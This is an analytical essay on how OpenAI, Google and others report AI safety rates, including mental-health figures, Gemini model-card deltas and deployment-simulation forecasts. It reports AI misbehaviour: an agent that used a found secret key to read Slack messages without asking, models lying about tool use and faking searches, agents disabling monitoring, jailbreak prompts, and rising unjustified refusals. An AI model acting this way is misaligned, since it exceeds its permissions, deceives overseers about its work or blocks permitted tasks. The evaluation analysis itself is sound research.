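| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | −42% | about −80% |

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* took the 91% to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% comes from more than 1,000 test conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to handle them badly, and the company warned that such error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

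To estimate how many bad replies about suicide ChatGPT gives in a week, we would need to know how many messages show signs of suicide risk and what share of the replies to them are bad in ordinary use. OpenAI's rates imply about 9 million such messages a week. OpenAI didn't publish the share of bad replies, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

| Assumed share of bad replies | Bad replies per week |
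|---|---|
| 9%, the failure rate on the hard test | 810,000 |
| 1% | 90,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 |

OpenAI probably had an estimate of the missing rate, since calculating a 65% fall would normally require one estimate from before the update and one from after. If the later rate was 1%, the earlier one was about 2.9%, and the update cut bad replies from roughly 257,000 a week to 90,000. If the later rate was 0.1%, the update cut them from about 26,000 a week to 9,000.

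The failures in OpenAI's post are replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior", which could include harmless ones, such as a sensible answer that leaves out a helpline number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes its tests as checking for content that the company's policies disallow, which sounds more serious. Yet the two documents report the same scores for psychosis and emotional reliance, apart from rounding, so readers can't tell whether the remaining failures were imperfect replies or disallowed content.

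OpenAI reported that its clinical experts agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the responses they rated. Even with a definition of harm and a rate from real use, an estimate of weekly harm would therefore depend on who judged the replies. It also wouldn't show whether 90,000 bad replies had gone to 90,000 people or to a few thousand people in long conversations.

### The dispute over "extremely rare"

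OpenAI said that conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those about psychosis or suicidal thinking, are "extremely rare", and that small differences in measurement can therefore change the reported rates considerably. At a rate of 0.01% of messages, finding 1,000 with signs of psychosis or mania would require a random sample of about 10 million, so OpenAI also relies on difficult tests.

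OpenAI also explained that a detector must raise some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. False alarms can distort the user rate more than the message rate. If the detector wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless messages, it would produce about 180,000 false alarms a week, a tenth of the 1.8 million messages in the psychosis figure. If each false alarm fell on a different user, and one flagged message was enough for OpenAI to count that user, those users would make up almost a third of the 560,000 people. The detector would also miss some people in distress. OpenAI published neither the detector's precision nor its recall, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

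Many journalists led with the number of people. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Casey Newton wrote that the rates might look low as percentages but were "disturbingly large in absolute terms". As with hate speech on Facebook, a small percentage can still be a large count, and 0.15% of ChatGPT's users is more than a million people. It is fair to call these cases rare when explaining why they are hard to measure, but that offers little reassurance about a service of this size.

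Absolute numbers can also mislead, because they grow with a product's popularity. At the same 0.15% rate, a chatbot with 8 million weekly users would have only 12,000 users showing explicit suicidal signs. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At an unchanged rate, that growth would raise ChatGPT's count from 1.2 million to at least 1.5 million.

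Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay (also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*) that the disclosure was a small step and lacked earlier figures to show whether the problem had improved. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as Meta, YouTube and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes an earlier post in which Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

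OpenAI compared its August and October models, but it gave no earlier rates of distress and no starting rate for bad replies in real use. Adler's proposal would need both rates over time. Falling distress rates wouldn't prove that the model had become safer, since they could fall because users had changed or had started to send more messages about other things.

OpenAI cautioned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change. It had already handled a similar problem in its tests. When it created new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, it ran them on the August model as well as the newer one, so that both had scores on the same scale. If it keeps suitable samples of old messages, it could likewise run a new detector on them. Otherwise, it could run the old and new detectors together for a few weeks and publish both results.

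### What a weekly rate leaves out

Readers can't convert ChatGPT's weekly rate into a yearly one without knowing how often the same users show signs of distress again. The table gives three possibilities, all with a weekly rate of 0.15% and the same 800 million people using ChatGPT every week.

| How often each affected user shows explicit signs | Users affected in a year | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
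| Every week | 1.2 million | 0.15% |
| In four weeks of the year | 15.6 million | 1.95% |
| In one week of the year | 62.4 million | 7.8% |

People start and stop using ChatGPT, so more people use it over a year than in any one week. To calculate a yearly rate, OpenAI would have to count each account affected during the year once and divide by the number of accounts active that year.

The window also matters when comparing ChatGPT's users with the general public. Platformer cited an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year, while OpenAI's figure covers a week. If everyone in that 12.6% used ChatGPT every week and showed signs in just one week of the year, the weekly rate for the age group would average about 0.24%. The figures also cover different populations, and many people who have such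 thoughts never type them into a chatbot. The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less troubled than other people, or whether the chatbot makes anyone worse.

### No second set of rates in 2026

Newton hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months to a year, but it doesn't appear to have done so. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page listed child-safety reports and government requests for user data, among other things, but no series on mental health.

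In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which tests how models respond in realistic mental health conversations. It measures the quality of replies, not how many users are in distress. In October the company issued its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report found that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without the same figure for similar conversations that had no reminder, readers cannot tell how many of those teenagers would have stopped anyway.

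ChatGPT's teen version can alert parents to conversations about self-harm, and the share of these alerts that it fails to send would be a true failure rate. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, by the non-profit Common Sense Media, listed that share among the things OpenAI had not disclosed. Common Sense Media then tested more than a dozen accounts and reported that alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. A test this small can reveal a fault but can't measure how often real families encounter it.

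The best comparison over time comes from Transluce, an outside research group. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 versions of AI models from several developers, using more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of these conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. Every model faced the same simulated users, so the improvement can't be due to a change in who was using them. But Transluce designed many of those users as difficult edge cases, so multiplying its percentages by OpenAI's 560,000 people would not give a count of real users harmed.

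### Child-safety reports: a count with no denominator

OpenAI does publish comparable figures for child safety. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI discloses how many reports it made and how many pieces of content they covered. TechStory gives the 2024 figures.

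| January to June | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Reports rose by 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The increase could mean more abuse, more users or better detection. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that a company may also have changed its criteria for reporting. OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases.

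The choice of unit matters even without a denominator. From 2024 to 2025, the number of reports grew 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025, which suggests that OpenAI's way of reporting, or the kind of case it reported, changed along with the volume.

Dividing by users would show whether reports had grown faster than ChatGPT's audience. Dividing by the number of files and messages OpenAI checked would help show whether reports rose because it was checking more. If OpenAI had checked twice as many items in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, reports per item checked would have fallen by about 16%.

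## Gemini: changes reported without a starting rate

OpenAI's child-safety reports give counts that readers can't turn into rates. The model cards for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, show how much a failure rate has changed since an earlier model, but not the rate itself. Since July 2026, the cards have labelled these changes as percentage points and marked whether lower or higher is better. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card it published in September, still left out the starting rates.

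The safety tests use a program to judge whether a model's responses break Google's content policies, which ban hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous instructions, among other things. Another test checks whether the model refuses borderline prompts that it should answer. Here are the entries from the September card beside those from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

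| Test | 2.5 Pro Preview against 1.5 Pro | 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | −8.6% | −10.4% | −0.4pp |
| Multilingual safety | −1.87% | +0.2% (non-egregious) | +5.4pp |
| Image to text safety | −2.8% | +3.1% (non-egregious) | 0.0pp |
| Tone | +7.9% | +7.9% | +0.2pp |
| Instruction following | +10.9% | not listed | not listed |
| Unjustified refusals | not listed | +3.7% (non-egregious) | +1.1pp |

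All three cards define a score as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease in performance" compared with the older model. "Absolute" suggests percentage points, but "performance" is confusing because a model performs better when its violations decrease. In the 2.5 card, Google DeepMind explained that a decrease meant the model broke the rules less often. The Gemini 3 Pro card has no such explanation for the safety tests and relies on green and red text instead. Someone who copied the table without its colours could easily read −10.4% as a decline in safety.

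Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) labels the column more clearly, as "percentage point increase/decrease". The earlier changes were probably percentage points too. In a separate test of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Google published both rates and changes for attacks hidden in emails. One attack worked on three newer models 52.0%, 68.0% and 40.8% of the time, and Google listed falls of 44.2%, 28.2% and 55.4%. Each pair adds up to 96.2%, the older model's rate, so the falls must be in percentage points. Readers can't check the safety tables this way because those tables contain only the changes.

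### One entry under three starting rates

Suppose a card shows a change of −10%, close to the text result for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Starting rate | New rate if −10% means percentage points | New rate if −10% is a relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 12% | 2% | 10.8% |
| 1% | impossible | 0.9% |

Even if readers know that the change is in percentage points, they can't work out the new model's failure rate without the starting rate. The new model could fail on almost a third of the prompts or on hardly any, and it could have a quarter fewer violations than the old one or five-sixths fewer.

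A reported drop sets a minimum for the older model's failure rate, because a rate can't fall below zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have broken Google's policies in at least about 10.4% of the text tests behind the Gemini 3 Pro card. A rise sets a minimum for the newer model, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have failed at least about 5.4% of the multilingual tests. The true rates could be far higher, and these minimums are weak evidence about ordinary use.

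Without the starting rate, readers also can't tell whether a change is large. A rise of 5.4 points would almost double a rate of 6% but increase a rate of 40% by only about an eighth. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash had "regressed slightly" in languages other than English. Two months earlier, when multilingual violations had fallen by 5.45 points, the company wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor.

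The cards don't give the number of prompts either, so small changes could be due to chance. If two equally safe models each had a true failure rate of 12%, and Google tested them on separate random samples of 1,000 prompts, their measured rates could differ by 2.8 points by chance. With 10,000 prompts each, that chance difference would be about 0.9 points. Using the same prompts for both models would usually make it smaller. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a rise of 1.17 points in text violations and describes the model as performing similarly to the previous one. That description is fair if the test was small, but less so if it was large.

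OpenAI made a similar claim in March 2023, when it said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This was a relative change, so the rate could have fallen from 40% to 7.2%, from 12% to 2.2%, or from 1% to 0.18%. OpenAI gave only the relative change, while Google gives only the change in percentage points. Either company could have let readers calculate the starting rate by reporting both. If a fall of 10.4 points were also a relative fall of 82%, the starting rate would be 10.4 ÷ 0.82, or 12.7%, and the new rate would be 2.3%.

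### Why successive changes can't be added up

Each card compares a model with an earlier one, so a reader might try to add the changes together. The longest chain of comparisons covers the Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. It starts with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) and continues with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the three later cards.

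| Models compared | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2.5 | −3.1% | +0.1% non-egregious | −10.4% |
| 3.5 against 3 | −3.9% | −2.6% | +0.8% (non-egregious) |
| 3.6 against 3.5 | −1.35% | −5.45% | +0.25% |
| 3.7 against 3.6 | +1.17pp | −0.48pp | +0.84pp |
| 3.8 against 3.7 | −0.4pp | +5.4pp | +1.1pp |
| Simple total, in points | −7.58 | −3.03 | −7.41 |

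Google warns that results in one card aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because it keeps refining the automated judge and updating the prompts. The totals in the last row would be valid only if the tests had stayed the same.

Problems can arise if a developer compares model B with model A on one test, then makes the test harder and compares model C with model B.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Published change |
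|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 12% | 8% | not tested | −4 points |
| New test | 20% | 25% | 22% | −3 points |

The published changes add up to an improvement of 7 points, yet C fails more often than A on the new test. The changes can be added only if B, which ends one comparison and starts the next, has the same failure rate on both tests. Its rates could differ if the developer trained B to handle the old prompts without making it safer on new ones. This is a real risk because Google runs the tests in its tables during development. To guard against it, Google keeps a separate set of prompts from the model's developers and uses it for release decisions, but Google DeepMind described those results only as "low violation rates".

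Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much a reported change can depend on the test and the version of the model. In May 2025, the preview version's violation rate was 8.6 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on text and 2.8 points lower on images. Google later updated its tests and compared a newer version of 2.5 Pro with the same 1.5 model. The text improvement shrank to 0.9 points, and the image violation rate was 1.8 points higher than the older model's, while the multilingual improvement grew from 1.87 points to 3.5. Because Google changed both the tests and the model, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

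Definitions can also change between cards. The 3.7 Flash card describes the tone test as measuring the tone of the model's refusals, while the 3.8 card describes it as measuring the tone of its responses. If the test changed along with the wording, the denominator may have grown from refusals to all responses. Both cards also have a footnote that names Gemini 3 Flash as the comparison for tone, though the column headings name 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. The footnote is probably left over from the 3.5 card, where it was correct.

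A series of small changes can also hide a trend. Unjustified refusals rose in each of the last four Flash comparisons, and Google described them as low every time. If the tests were comparable, the total rise was 3 points. Running Gemini 3 Flash and 3.8 Flash on the same current test would show whether refusals have increased.

### What "non-egregious" leaves out

Google labeled three of the increases in the Gemini 3 Pro table "non-egregious." Google DeepMind explained that people review the responses its program flags, and that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. False positives aren't failures, but non-egregious violations are real failures that Google considers less serious. Google doesn't report in the card how many there were of each, or how it decides whether a violation is egregious.

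If the image test had 1,000 prompts, the rise of 3.1 points would mean 31 more failures. All 31 could be mistakes by the judge, or all could be real but mild violations. "Overwhelmingly" would also allow for one or two serious ones. Google gave more detail about Gemini 2.5, reporting that the confirmed losses came mostly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. That gives readers some basis for deciding whether they agree.

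The label appears only beside increases, so a decrease in total violations can hide an increase in egregious ones. Violations could drop from 200 per 1,000 prompts to 96 while egregious ones rose from 1 to 5, and the table would show only −10.4%. Nothing suggests that this happened with Gemini, and Google's manual review should catch such an increase.

The label's meaning is even less clear for refusals. Google doesn't define an egregious refusal, though refusing to explain the symptoms of an overdose could do far more harm than refusing to write a rude joke. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google dropped the label from individual entries and kept only the general statement about its review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how the company evaluates the severity of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The Gemini 3 Pro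 and 3.8 Flash cards have no similar explanation for their content-safety results.

### Would publishing the rates mislead people?

Google doesn't explain in these cards why it leaves out the rates, but there is a good argument for reporting changes. Journalists might quote a failure rate on hard prompts as if it applied to ordinary use, as ABC7 News did with OpenAI's. Readers might also compare it with another company's rate on easier prompts. And if a developer made its tests harder, its model would appear to have become less safe, which could discourage the developer from improving the tests. Comparing two models on the same prompts avoids much of the problem.

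But a change in percentage points also depends on which prompts are in the test. If a developer doubled the size of a test by adding easy prompts that both models handle safely, a fall of 10 points would become a fall of 5.

Besides running its standard tests, Google had other AI models invent attacks on Gemini and published the results. The rate at which the attacks produced dangerous content fell 19.2 points, from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for 2.5 Pro. On the updated text test, the fall between the same two models was 0.9 points. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks covered only one kind of violation. Google has thus been willing to publish high failure rates from a deliberately difficult test.

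Other developers also publish absolute rates. OpenAI did so, with a warning, for its mental health tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests but 0.30 (30%) on AgentHarm, a public test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. The 0.00 alone could badly mislead readers about the model, and because it is rounded, the true rate could be almost 0.5%. But the table includes both rates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the test.

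Google's cards have drawn criticism for other omissions. When the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in April 2025, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that it lacked key safety results, such as details of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The later cards describe red-teaming by people but give no figures for it. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash met the company's "launch thresholds" for child safety, but it didn't give the thresholds or the model's scores.

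The argument about misleading comparisons justifies testing both models on the same prompts and warning readers that the prompts are hard, but not withholding the two rates, which Google must already have to calculate the change. Some people will ignore a warning, but others can use the published rates to correct them.

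## OpenAI: failures on hard prompts and failures in ordinary use

OpenAI publishes the absolute failure rates that Google leaves out of its model cards, and for some models it publishes two rates for the same kind of failure. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in response to 5.2% of a set of hard prompts. It also gives OpenAI's forecast that Sol would do so in about 0.07% of its replies in ordinary use.

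The two rates also moved in opposite directions. On the hard prompts, Sol failed slightly less often than the earlier GPT-5.5, which failed on 5.6%. In ordinary use, OpenAI expected failures to rise by 40%, from about 0.05%. The small fall on hard prompts may be due to chance, but someone who saw only that result would have had no warning of the predicted rise.

### How OpenAI chooses its hard prompts

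OpenAI calls its hard prompts Production Benchmarks, which are conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI says it built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

OpenAI wants the model itself to behave well, so it runs these tests without the filters and other safeguards around the model. The finished product may therefore fail less often. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI noted that it applies an extra safeguard against graphic erotic content, which these tests leave out.

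GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates ranged from 1.3% for non-violent crime to 29.2% for gore. In the other six categories, they were between 1.8% and 6.6%. OpenAI reports that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did at least as well.

Some of the tests appear to be very small. Every gore score in the GPT-5.6 table is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that the test has 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Terra and Luna, the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, would have failed on 26 and 27, and their difference from GPT-5.5 is less likely to be chance. The extremism scores fit a test of 53 prompts, and three older models scored 100% on it. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 53 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6% on similar prompts.

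### Why tests built from old failures favour new models

Imagine that an old model and a new model are equally safe. Each fails on 100 of the same 1,000 difficult requests, and 40 of those failures are shared. If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails on all 100 and the new one fails on 40. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result. The gap on the first test grows if the developer also trains the new model to handle the requests the old one got wrong.

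One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests may show this effect. The company used attacker programs to write prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, then counted how often each model refused to help.

| Subject of the attack | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI said it expected low scores from the older models because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Sol's score therefore does not mean that it helps with 94% of dangerous biology requests in real use.

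Half the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. That helps check whether Astra learned to resist more than one style of attack, but Astra still has the advantage of facing prompts aimed at older models. OpenAI also ran a fairer comparison, in which the attacker adapts to each model's answers. Astra improved on that test too, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

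Newer models don't always score better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 19.4% of hard prompts about sexual content, up from 14.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant. On gore, the failure rate rose from 13.3% to 29.7%. If a test favours the newer model, a worse score for that model is more convincing than a better one. The advantage shrinks when both models are newer than the test. OpenAI refers only to its "existing models", so readers can't tell which comparisons are affected.

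Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. If two models pass 998 and 999 of 1,000 prompts, the test can't show which is safer. For this reason, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it planned to stop publishing results on an older set of prompts and move to harder, longer conversations, where it expected lower scores. A switch like this raises the published failure rate even if no model has changed.

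A model's score on a test with the same name can also change from one system card to the next. GPT-5.5 failed on 2.1% of the prompts about violent crime in the results OpenAI published with that model, but on 6.0% in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI says it tests the latest version of each older model, and that its policies, judges and prompts change over time. It advises against comparing scores across cards.

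### Replaying real conversations

A test made of difficult prompts can't tell OpenAI how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that the company developed for that purpose. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of messages that people sent to an existing model. It keeps the conversation up to each message, deletes everything after it, and removes information that could identify the user.
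2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking.
4. Another AI model judges every reply using fixed instructions for each kind of failure. The number of failures divided by the number of replies is the forecast.
5. After releasing the new model, OpenAI uses the same judge on its real replies and compares the result with the forecast.

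If the judge finds 60 harassing replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 45 per 100,000, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also compared failures on hard prompts with failures in real use. These are some of their figures for GPT-5.4.

| Type of failure | Share of hard prompts | Share of real replies | Hard-prompt rate ÷ real rate |
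|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | about 150 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | – |

The ratio varies too much to estimate ordinary failure rates by dividing every hard-prompt rate by the same number. The order of the categories also changes, since graphic violence failures were much more common than sexual content failures on the hard prompts but one-eighth as common in real use.

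One reason is that some difficult requests are more common than others. If prompts like those in the harassment test caused all of GPT-5.4's harassment failures in real use, and the model failed on 21% of them, those prompts would make up about 0.3% of real traffic (0.063% ÷ 21%). The same calculation gives about 0.08% for graphic violence. It doesn't work for extremism or non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt but still failed in real use. Those failures must have come from requests the tests covered poorly, or from occasional bad replies to requests the model usually handles well.

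### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, including disallowed content and dishonesty such as lying about tool use. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and updated the forecasts afterwards, still before looking at the real results.

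The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall. Among the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. But the choice of cases affects this comparison.

| Cases included | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
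| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All changes | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Three of the hard prompts' six misses in the top row come from the extremism test. Every model scored 100% on that test, so its scores predicted no change each time. Counting those ties as misses is fair, because the test gave no useful warning, but they show that an easy test is uninformative, not that hard prompts predict changes in the wrong direction. Large changes matter most to a decision about release, so focusing on them is reasonable too, but a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large.

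The simulation also forecasts the size of each rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were about ten times larger. This table gives examples for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
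|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation detected the threefold rise in lying about tools, which would have been valuable to know before release. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match the previous model would have given 11.0, a much smaller error.

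The simulation came closer than that simple assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score, which penalised large misses heavily, was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Splitting the cases by size of change favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change will do badly when rates change a lot.

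The simulation outperformed rates estimated from hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories. The count was 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected errors in their analysis, one of which had made the hard-prompt estimates look worse than they were. They acknowledge that the corrected result can't count as a confirmatory test, because they had already seen the outcomes.

The researchers blame most of the largest errors on differences between their simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5, which suggests the method can improve. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested its simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the median error was a factor of 1.2. This test checks how well the company copied the product, but not how well it can predict a new model's behaviour.

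OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with the real rates. That comparison, the fifth step, is important because it can expose a bad forecast, so OpenAI needs to keep the old method running long enough to complete it.

The predicted 40% rise in sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than the method's median error in the earlier study. OpenAI reduced this problem by comparing a simulation of Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would partly cancel out. But OpenAI used a statistical test with a false positive rate of up to 10% and did not correct for testing several kinds of failure, so the rise could be a false alarm.

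### What the ordinary-use rate leaves out

Williams and colleagues didn't sample all of OpenAI's traffic. They included only conversations with the slower "Thinking" models in ChatGPT, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- temporary chats
- conversations with file attachments
- employees' conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
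- the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

OpenAI cites privacy rules for excluding users who opt out, and the researchers cite technical limits for excluding attachments. Both reasons are understandable, but people in the excluded groups may behave differently. Someone planning a crime might prefer a temporary chat. Suppose the sample covers two-thirds of all replies and has a failure rate of 60 per 100,000. The overall rate is 100 per 100,000 if the excluded third fails three times as often, and about 47 if it fails a third as often. The check after release can't detect such a difference because it leaves out the same groups.

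The check may also fail to reveal the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of all harassing replies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half what they should be. For rare failures, false alarms matter more. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50,000 adds 2 failures per 100,000, which would be a large share of GPT-5.4's measured extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000.

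The forecasts also give failures per reply, not per user. Like Facebook's prevalence rate, they can't show whether many users each see an occasional failure or a few users see most of them. OpenAI did give rates by both user and message when it estimated how many ChatGPT users were in distress.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share them in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models.

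Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have a lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat forecasts are useful for spotting large differences between models but are weak evidence about small ones.

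Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so a model had few chances to fail partway through complicated work.

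Public conversations, unlike private ones, can be used to test every company's models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic test that uses invented scenarios. The replay and Petri ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

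The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. It repeats the comparison with a different judge, o3, and reports almost the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share that preference. Because WildChat is public, another company or an independent group could repeat the test with its own judge.

### Astra's coding tasks

OpenAI used a similar simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding work. Both models redid the final stage of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. Another AI model imitated the tools so neither model could damage real systems. A monitor rated any misbehaviour on a scale up to 4.

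OpenAI said in its summary of the results that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. This is accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on the severity threshold.

| Severity of flag | Share of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of tasks, GPT-6 Astra | Relative fall | Absolute fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% | 5.84 points |
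| 3 or higher | 0.135% (73 flags) | 0.063% (34 flags) | 53% | 0.072 points |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | none | none |

Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Milder flags are often for overstating confidence or success. OpenAI had good reason to emphasise the serious cases in its headline, but flagged tasks of all levels fell by about 30%, and Astra still received a flag on about one task in seven.

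Because there were few serious flags, the size of the fall is uncertain. If the tasks were independent, a drop from 73 flags to 34 would be consistent with a true fall of about 30% to 69%. OpenAI later ran the test on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, which received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a fall of 36%, with a range of about 6% to 57% under the same assumption.

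A total can also hide changes in the kind of misbehaviour. Astra received fewer mild flags overall, but more for searching for login credentials. In one serious case, an employee asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

A coding agent may take many actions during one task, so a rate per action would be much lower than the rate per task, while a rate per working day could be much higher. At Astra's rate, an engineer who gave it 20 tasks a day would see a serious flag about once every 80 working days. A company with 1,000 such engineers would see about 12 or 13 a day. OpenAI also cautions that the results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to risks for outside customers, whose work may be different.

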